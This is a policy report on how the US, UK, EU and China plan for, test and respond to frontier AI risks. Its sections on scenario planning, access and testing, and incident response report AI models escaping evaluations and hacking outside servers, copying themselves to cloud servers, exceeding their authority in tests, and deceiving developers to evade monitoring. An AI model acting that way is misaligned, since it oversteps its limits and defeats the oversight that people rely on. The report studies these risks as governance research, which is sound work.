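Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working out those arrangements. Planners begin with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber attacks. To avoid choosing only the disasters they already fear, they divide each class using three two-way distinctions. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has been improving itself. This gives eight combinations, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one. American planners in the 2000s had no such check, and 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up a federal list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism.

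The planners then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The paper discusses several, including detecting a problem, verifying a developer's claims, containing a model or the computers it runs on, restoring services, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries.

For each scenario, the planners ask three yes-or-no questions about a capability:

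1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
3. Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

Finally, they choose a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, they count the scenarios in which a capability is needed and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. A government that cares most about the worst outcomes can instead count only the severe scenarios in which the capability is effective and has no substitute. Neither rule uses probabilities, so officials who disagree about the future can still use the same table.

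One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud servers. The planners have to work out who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. One relevant capability is containing computing power, in this case by making the cloud company shut down the servers.

Suppose the model copies itself on Monday, the developer notices on Wednesday and officials hear about it on Thursday. The government needs the shutdown power from Monday but can't use it until Thursday, and then only if its orders can reach the servers. The planners therefore rate the power as if officials first used it on Thursday. If ministers would have to pass a new law first, the answer to the second question is no. If the cloud company would shut the servers down voluntarily, the answer to the third may also be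 no. Faster reporting by the developer could save a day, and faster detection up to two more, but no shutdown power could shorten these delays.

In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked highest under nearly every ranking rule. Preparation mattered most for loss of control. In 62% of the combinations of capability and loss-of-control scenario, governments would need the capability but could not improvise it, compared with 36% for cyber attacks. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government missing one of those 12 might still fail.

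These ratings are the research team's own judgements, and the team treats the ranking as tentative. Coordination probably came top partly because it helps a little in almost any crisis. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system in 32%. A government that followed only the no-regret ranking could end up well coordinated but unable to shut down a dangerous AI system.

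The method also depends on scenarios, and the researchers admit that theirs fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. Their criticism is of plans built around a few hand-picked scenarios, and of scenario work that stops before listing what the government must be able to do.

Britain could use the method in a process it already has. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the process lacks a set of AI scenarios and a body responsible for working out what those scenarios would require.

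### The British taskforce, money and verification

The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce is an obvious candidate for that job, although ministers created it mainly for other purposes. In July, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) described the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. AISI moved into the same central office. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott was the official in charge.

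The taskforce's work on risk became more prominent over the following months. In September it gained a security adviser, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October Narayan told Parliament that the taskforce was leading the government's wider work on the benefits and risks of AI. In November the prime minister created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain therefore has senior people with direct access to the prime minister, but none of these announcements lists the crises they must be ready for.

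Most of the security money in the October package is for threats that officials already understand fairly well. HM Treasury allocated £165 million of the £415 million to biosecurity and £130 million to cyber defence, together about 71% of the total. The biosecurity money includes funding for the new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The cyber money includes a £25 million fund for British security companies. Much of this spending would be useful even if AI added little to either threat, which is close to what capability-based planners recommend.

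The other £120 million is for AISI, whose testing and research are the part of the package most likely to uncover a danger nobody has planned for. No money is set aside specifically for loss of control, although AISI can spend some of its share on that.

Britain's plans for verifying developers' claims are much less advanced. If two rival companies agreed not to train models above a certain size, neither would want to show the other its code, and a government inspector might not be able to tell from outside a data centre what the chips were doing. In principle, chips that kept a tamper-proof record of their work would let the inspector check that the companies were keeping the agreement without seeing their models.

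Narayan told Parliament that managing AI risks may increasingly depend on this kind of independent checking, and promised to "explore" how British expertise in hardware could help. He did not say who would do this, by when, or with what funding. The package that followed included investment in chip design in Edinburgh, but HM Treasury presented it as a source of jobs and training.

Prime Minister Burnham made a broader commitment on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. AISI's task is fairly specific, since it is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain also hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. But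 Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, so they can still refuse an inspection.

### American research on controlling AI

The White House's clearest commitment on poorly understood risks is to research. Its 2025 plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping an AI system within set limits, and robustness means that the system still works properly when somebody tries to trick it. The plan also asks for the next national AI research strategy to prioritise these subjects, and for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

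The recommendations specify the work and who will do it, but not when it will happen or how it will be funded. Research is a good investment under great uncertainty, because a tool that shows why a model made a decision would help with ordinary errors as well as loss of control. But no company has to use the results, so a method for detecting deception could work well in a university laboratory and still be missing from every product.

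*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, called the plan an ambitious foundation but said it left gaps in coverage and open questions about legal authority. The report recommended preparing contingency plans for AI risks so that officials could change policy quickly. One of these contingency plans would set out how to make information-sharing and dangerous-capability tests compulsory if voluntary arrangements with AI companies proved inadequate. Officials could write it now without imposing any requirements on the companies.

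### Chinese official texts on loss of control

Chinese official writing on loss of control has become much more alarming in 2026. In July, after OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, 钟 (2026) discussed the danger in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The commentary cited AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control, and fellow pioneer Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. It concluded that more and more people see the risk as real. It also blamed the United States for giving too little attention to safety and criticised the EU for regulation strict enough to hold back innovation.

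In November, *Qiushi* itself published a stronger warning. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). Because *Qiushi* is the party's own journal, the warning is better evidence of concern near the top of the Chinese state than an entry in TC260's technical catalogue.

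Both texts call, in identical words, for building up laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for always keeping AI under human control, but neither creates any duties. TC260's framework includes a very similar list, so this is probably agreed official wording. None of the three names a responsible ministry or sets a date. 青 also calls for "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not define them.

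The essay recommends that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and move to harder ones as trust grows. This may be realistic, but it would delay cooperation on the danger the essay presents as most alarming.

The most practical Chinese proposals come from Hu Naying, a researcher at CAICT, a state research institute for information technology. In *AI越界警示* (2026), published in 新华每日电讯, she writes that recent incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control. But in CAICT's tests, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions. She writes that China still needs better methods for testing highly autonomous models and monitoring them after release.

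Hu recommends independent tests before such models are released, and new tests whenever they receive a major update, new tools or wider permissions. Hu also recommends requiring a person to confirm any action that involves money, important data or production equipment. For now, these are one researcher's recommendations, and they are not binding unless a regulator adopts them. TC260's guidance could eventually lead to binding standards of this kind, as it did for labels on AI-generated content.

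### Plan in detail or wait for evidence?

Detailed plans for poorly understood risks can become outdated. The American emergency scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Governments can also spend too early on the wrong equipment. For example, a government that bought equipment to isolate a rogue AI in a few large data centres would waste much of the money if the dangerous models turned out to run on ordinary office computers. Premature rules can also hold back useful products to prevent a harm that never comes.

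Egan and colleagues argue that a wait-and-see approach would be "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because protective measures take time to develop, though they accept that policy should not rest only on speculative fears. Even a fairly simple measure can take a long time, as the 18-month wait for new American DNA screening rules showed. Such a delay is too long if AISI is right that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Egan and colleagues also warn that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

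There is a strong case for delaying expensive equipment and rules written for one type of model, but a weak one for delaying inexpensive preparations that would be useful in many crises. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two such preparations: choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking the government's working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Governments built such networks only after the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic had begun.

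Emergency powers are harder to agree on, even though drafting a law costs little. A minister who can order any data centre to shut down might stop a model that is out of control, or might use the power against a company that had angered the government. Any such power would need a narrow definition of the emergency, a time limit and quick court review.

A government that prefers to wait could still commit to publishing its warning signs, paying for them to be tracked and reviewing the results every six months. It could also draft emergency legislation without asking Parliament to pass it. A government that wants to act now could pass that legislation, rehearse a shutdown with cloud companies and require developers to let inspectors check their claims.

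Both could make a promise like this hypothetical one: "By 30 June 2027 the Cabinet Office will name the department that takes charge if an AI model copies itself to outside servers, and publish the legal power that department would use to have the servers shut down." If no such power exists, Parliament would learn this before the power was needed.

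## Who tests advanced models, and what follows from the results?

Plans for dealing with a dangerous model are of little use if nobody knows it is dangerous, and governments rely on safety evaluations to find out. A tester gets access to the model, runs a test and reports a finding, and then someone decides whether to release it. The table shows who has the most power at each step.

| Step | US | UK | EU | China |
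|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer, who can refuse | Developer, who can refuse | European Commission, which can demand access | Internet regulator, for services offered to the public |
| Test | CAISI; the National Security Agency for cyber abilities | AISI | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Company or an assessor it hires |
| Finding | Officials and the developer; mostly secret | AISI, which publishes some results | Developer reports to the Commission's AI Office | Company reports to the regulator |
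| Release | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Regulator can hold back a public service |

### Getting access to a model

The White House's 2025 plan gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the lead in testing frontier models, with help from agencies that specialise in weapons and cyber attacks. The plan did not give CAISI the power to require developers to provide models for testing.

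Executive Order 14409 created a second route in June 2026, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. President Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop classified benchmarks (secret standard tests) of how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and can then give officials access to it for up to 30 days.

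According to the order's text on the White House website, those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public release may come later still. The order also rules out using this procedure to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models, so a developer can skip it. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, a model that is poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

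The administration had considered a longer review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The draft also left the Secretary of Commerce out of the consultations. Under the signed order, the other departments must consult the secretary through the director of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. CAISI, which leads testing in the 2025 plan, therefore has at most an advisory role in the 2026 procedure.

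Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an official confirmed this and said the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order therefore remains the best public guide to what companies have been asked to do.

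In Britain, AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no legal right to see a model before its release. The autumn talks to keep its access began at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and ended at the UN General Assembly in New York. Narayan then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not tell Parliament which companies had hesitated, what Britain had offered them or how long the arrangement would last. The US government took part in the talks, presumably because most of the developers are American and Washington has its own plans for early access.

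EU law gives officials a right of access to advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can then ask for documents. If these are not enough, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. A company that refuses risks a fine. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's right is much clearer for released models than for unreleased ones.

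China controls access to its market. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this includes most chatbots. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

### Choosing and running the tests

Because the American benchmarks are secret, developers can't train a model to pass them, and hostile governments can't learn which attacks American officials fear most. But nobody outside the government can tell if officials set the threshold too high or choose a poor test.

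The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already work with defence agencies and have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time to a review that lasts 30 days at most. But the order already requires the NSA's director to consult several other officials, so adding one more technical opinion should be manageable.

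Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the government should check powerful systems against safety benchmarks that are public and that people can interpret. But developers could train their models to do well on a fully public test, so it would be safer to publish each test's design and results and keep the current questions secret.

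In the EU, developers do most of the testing themselves. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate any model with systemic risk using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

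Chinese companies test their services with a bank of questions. TC260's 2024 requirements, the basis for a national standard, called for at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. Reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

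Most of those 31 categories concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's legal rights, so a chatbot could pass without anyone finding out whether it can hack into a bank. Research institutions such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do test for more dangerous abilities. Several of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network founded in 2025 that represents Chinese testers abroad. It is not a regulator and cannot make a developer hand over a model.

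### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. A model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when something fails, without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a way in.

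AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, explains that the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a path through a carefully secured network where nobody had planted one.

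AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a typical run took nearly three times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success in about four months. AISI accepts that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

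AISI was as surprised by how the models got in as by the score. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen a model do in its ranges. This matters to defenders because many security products work by recognising techniques that attackers have used before.

The test has several limits, most of which AISI pointed out. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect what the public can get from the released versions, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Disabling the safeguards still makes sense, because officials need to know what would happen if someone bypassed them or stole the model.

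Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network, so the test cannot show whether the models could escape notice. An attentive team might have time to spot a 15-hour attack, although many companies have nobody on duty overnight.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started inside the network. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

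The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the attack easier, because there was less to search, or harder, because there were fewer ways in and no employees to trick. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. It hasn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result gives no reason to think OpenAI's models are the most dangerous.

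### Reporting the findings

According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, finishing on 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and safeguards, on 17 November and launched the model at about the same time. AISI published its results on 1 December, so the public learned what the British government had found about two weeks after they could start using the model. Earlier publication might have helped attackers as well as defenders, but it would also have let outsiders question the release before it happened.

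American findings are harder to follow. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

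The White House wants American companies to win a race with China, so it would not welcome a test result that delays an American model. Informal reporting does not prove that anyone has altered a finding, but if CAISI published its results, outside specialists could check whether political pressure had affected them.

In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time they put the model on the market. They don't have to publish the full report, only a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. China's internet regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered, but not their test scores.

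### Deciding whether to release the model

British and American officials can advise a developer against releasing a model, but no national law in either country lets them block a release because the model failed a safety test. The outside audits that some companies have accepted under a White House accord are also voluntary. OpenAI therefore judged GPT-6.2 Astra by its own rules. Under those rules, a model's cyber abilities reach the top risk level, "Critical", if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

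OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model. AISI's results support that rating, mainly on the second criterion, but they did not stop the release. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that after AISI's test it launched the model with tighter safeguards on risky cyber requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access. According to Thesis9, only approved security specialists can use a more permissive version, and OpenAI monitors their use.

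It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to AISI, because OpenAI had already been strengthening its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, that model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and a determined attacker can try many times.

The clearest government response came from the NCSC. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the results, Peter Haigh warned that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. The centre advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This advice is good but not compulsory, and the test gave British ministers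 no new power over OpenAI or any other developer.

If the European Commission's evaluation of a model raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These powers mainly help after a release, and a recall can't retrieve the copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

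China's regulator has more control before a launch, because a company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that needs registration until the filing is complete. But the regulator relies mainly on tests of what the chatbot says, so a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities might do well if its answers on politics were acceptable.

### Should access be voluntary or compulsory?

Voluntary access can be quick. AISI took no more than four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra and finished within about a week of its launch. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline when it requests access. These steps protect companies from arbitrary demands, but a developer that releases a new model every few weeks could be selling the next one before the procedure ends.

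Good testing also needs more cooperation from developers than a law can easily compel. OpenAI gave AISI a version without the usual cyber safeguards, whereas a company that resented the test might provide only slow access to the public version. Companies may share trade secrets more freely when they can choose what to show and can stop sharing if the tester leaks them. Governments also have secrets to protect. Their weapons specialists may have to tell a developer exactly which answer was dangerous, and will be more willing to do so if the two sides trust each other.

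The main weakness of voluntary access is that it can end. A new chief executive or a trade dispute could undo what Britain secured in the autumn talks. Developers also choose which models to offer and when, so the tester may never see a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff.

A tester that depends on invitations could also be reluctant to embarrass the companies that invite it. AISI's December report does not seem timid, but it agreed with OpenAI's own rating of the model, so it is not strong evidence of AISI's independence. A finding that a company had understated a danger would be stronger evidence. Narayan told Parliament that Britain can't rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their models, but it still relies on them to give AISI access.

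Compulsory access would also allow fairer comparisons. If every major developer had to submit its models to Zero Energy, buyers and ministers could see which models were most capable of attacks and which had the best safeguards. At present, a company that cooperates may get worse press than one that declines.

Thorough access is becoming more necessary because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning that testers can check, as AISI reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

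A legal right of access would not by itself make testing independent, since a government can put pressure on its own testers. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) warn that the American order's review periods and trusted-partner scheme, though voluntary, could become requirements in practice. A developer that wants government contracts may feel unable to refuse, and no statute would set out what officials may demand or how the developer could appeal.

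The case for a legal right to test models is stronger, provided officials use it only as a last resort. Parliament could give AISI the right to test any frontier model before its British release, with a short deadline, penalties for leaking trade secrets and a duty to publish a summary. AISI and the developers could still agree on the details of each test, as they do now, which would keep most of the current speed and trust. A developer might respond by launching later in Britain than elsewhere. A delay of a few weeks would be acceptable, but British hospitals and power companies would be exposed to attacks from anyone abroad who already had the model.

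## What happens when an AI incident occurs?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Suppose a city uses an AI agent to issue parking fines, and one Saturday the agent starts fining people who parked legally. The response has five stages:

1. Detection: monitoring software flags that fines have tripled, or angry drivers start phoning the council.
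2. Reporting: the council tells the agent's supplier and any regulator that needs to know.
3. Containment: staff switch off the agent and cancel its access to the payment system.
4. Recovery: the council refunds the drivers and issues fines by hand until it has a safe replacement.
5. Review: investigators find out why the agent failed and why nobody noticed sooner.

A delay at one stage hampers the next. For example, if nobody looks at the alert until Monday, the agent has two more days to send out fines. The main official texts cover the stages unevenly. The Chinese column in the table describes emergency guidelines that TC260 issued in September 2025.

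| Stage | US: 2025 plan | UK: October 2026 statement | China: emergency guidelines | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Critical AI systems should raise alerts | Ways to spot near misses, under consideration | Automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs | Developers monitor their models |
| Reporting | Sharing of known weaknesses | Under consideration | Mainly in separate cyber rules | Compulsory for serious incidents |
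| Containment | AI added to response teams' methods and equipment | Plans in development | Yes | Developers' corrective measures |
| Recovery | AI added to federal playbooks | Plans in development | Yes | Little detail |
| Review | AI added to federal playbooks | Under consideration | Yes, by the company itself | Causes, in the developer's report |

### American response teams and playbooks

The White House's 2025 plan recommended three measures to extend the methods that officials and companies already use to respond to cyber attacks to cover AI incidents too.

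The first recommendation is that NIST, including CAISI, should work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of the teams that help organisations after an attack. This equipment includes "fly-away kits", which are portable computers and tools that a team can take to the scene. A kit for AI incidents might need software that saves an agent's record of its actions and checks whether anyone has altered the model.

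The second measure is to revise CISA's playbooks, which guide federal agencies through a cyber incident from preparation to review. The White House wanted CISA to cover AI in the playbooks and to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult the chief AI officer, privacy officials and CAISI where appropriate. Consultation is sensible because a security officer who finds an AI agent behaving oddly in a benefits office might otherwise disconnect it at once, without knowing that it also approves emergency payments.

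The White House set no deadline for either measure, and it is unclear whether NIST and CISA have carried them out. CISA has lost many staff, and CAISI has no permanent leader, so an agency might struggle to get quick advice from either.

The third measure, sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, builds on an executive order from June 2025. The order gave defence, homeland security and intelligence officials until 1 November that year to add these vulnerabilities to their existing processes for tracking and responding to incidents. Gold Eagle carries out part of this measure, but it deals mainly with flaws in ordinary software.

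None of the three measures requires an AI developer to report an incident. Sharing a vulnerability warns others about a weakness, whereas reporting an incident tells them that someone has already exploited one. In the United States, the reporting requirement for AI developers comes from state laws.

### British plans for agents that cause serious harm

Narayan told Parliament in October 2026 that after a serious incident, officials need to find the cause quickly, stop the harm from spreading and help the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are helping to plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office said a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments are used to. Hundreds of companies may run the same faulty agent,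 so the harm may not be limited to one area as it is in a flood.

Narayan described this work as "the first steps" and promised more "in the weeks and months ahead". He did not say which body would take charge in an emergency, what the work would cost, or whether officials could order a company to switch off an agent. But in a speech the same day, he called a major attack like a recent breach of an Australian health system "likely, if not inevitable", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026).

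If passed as introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a legal duty for operators of essential services, and some of their suppliers, to give a first notice of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. Narayan said the government was also considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, how to reduce AI-driven risk across organisations, and how to ensure people learn from AI incidents. The Cabinet Office included loss of control among the risks that ministers want the strengthened regime to cover.

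In a written statement to Parliament, Narayan promised only to consider proposals, although *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that there "will" be amendments. The bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-October, so ministers had time to add amendments.

Near misses are hard to define. Officials would surely want to know if an agent at a water company tried to change the chlorine level in the supply and the control system blocked it, but they probably wouldn't want a report every time an agent tries to open a spreadsheet without permission. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers, which models count as "frontier" and what counts as an incident.

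### China's emergency system

China has the most complete written procedure. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A new National Emergency Response Plan added AI to this system in February 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". They conclude that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. This is plausible, but the list also includes data security, where few incidents are catastrophic.

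In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Several documents followed:

- A government white paper on national security promised tiered management and a rapid, effective response to risks from technologies such as AI.
- In September 2025 TC260 issued its emergency guidelines for generative AI services. These have ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and apply the four phases of the emergency law to AI companies.
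- In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include the monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

TC260 had published a draft of its guidelines four months before Xi's speech, so the speech did not start all of this work, but it probably made it a higher priority. Of the three documents, only the Cybersecurity Law is binding.

The rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, tested China's system in early 2026. The national cyber emergency centre warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally. The episode shows that Chinese officials can act quickly on an early warning, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a serious incident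 already under way.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators go further and require "frontier safety policies", which are written if-then commitments like those some AI companies already make. Regulators could refuse to register a public AI service unless its developer had such a policy and had tested the model for catastrophic risks. They also suggest setting up direct lines between developers and the authorities, having cloud companies check for models that are copying themselves, and running regular exercises based on past incidents and near misses.

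These are only proposals, and the researchers accept that frontier safety policies would help mainly with prevention and monitoring. They compare their approach to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. A country also needs to be able to respond when an incident occurs.

### Who has to report, and how fast?

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
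| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents": mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception by models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The same definition | A new state AI office | 72 hours |
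| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same bodies | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cyber breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |
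| UK cyber regulations of 2018 | Operators of essential services | Incidents that significantly disrupt the service, with or without AI | The sector's regulator | 72 hours |
| China's cyber incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Operators of networks | Cyber incidents above a set level of harm, with or without AI | Internet regulator or other authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

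How a law defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the four types in that definition require actual harm. One of these three is harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis by the California State Assembly describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

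The fourth type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether these conditions apply without an investigation, even though reports are meant to give officials the facts they need to investigate.

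The definition had its first public test in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

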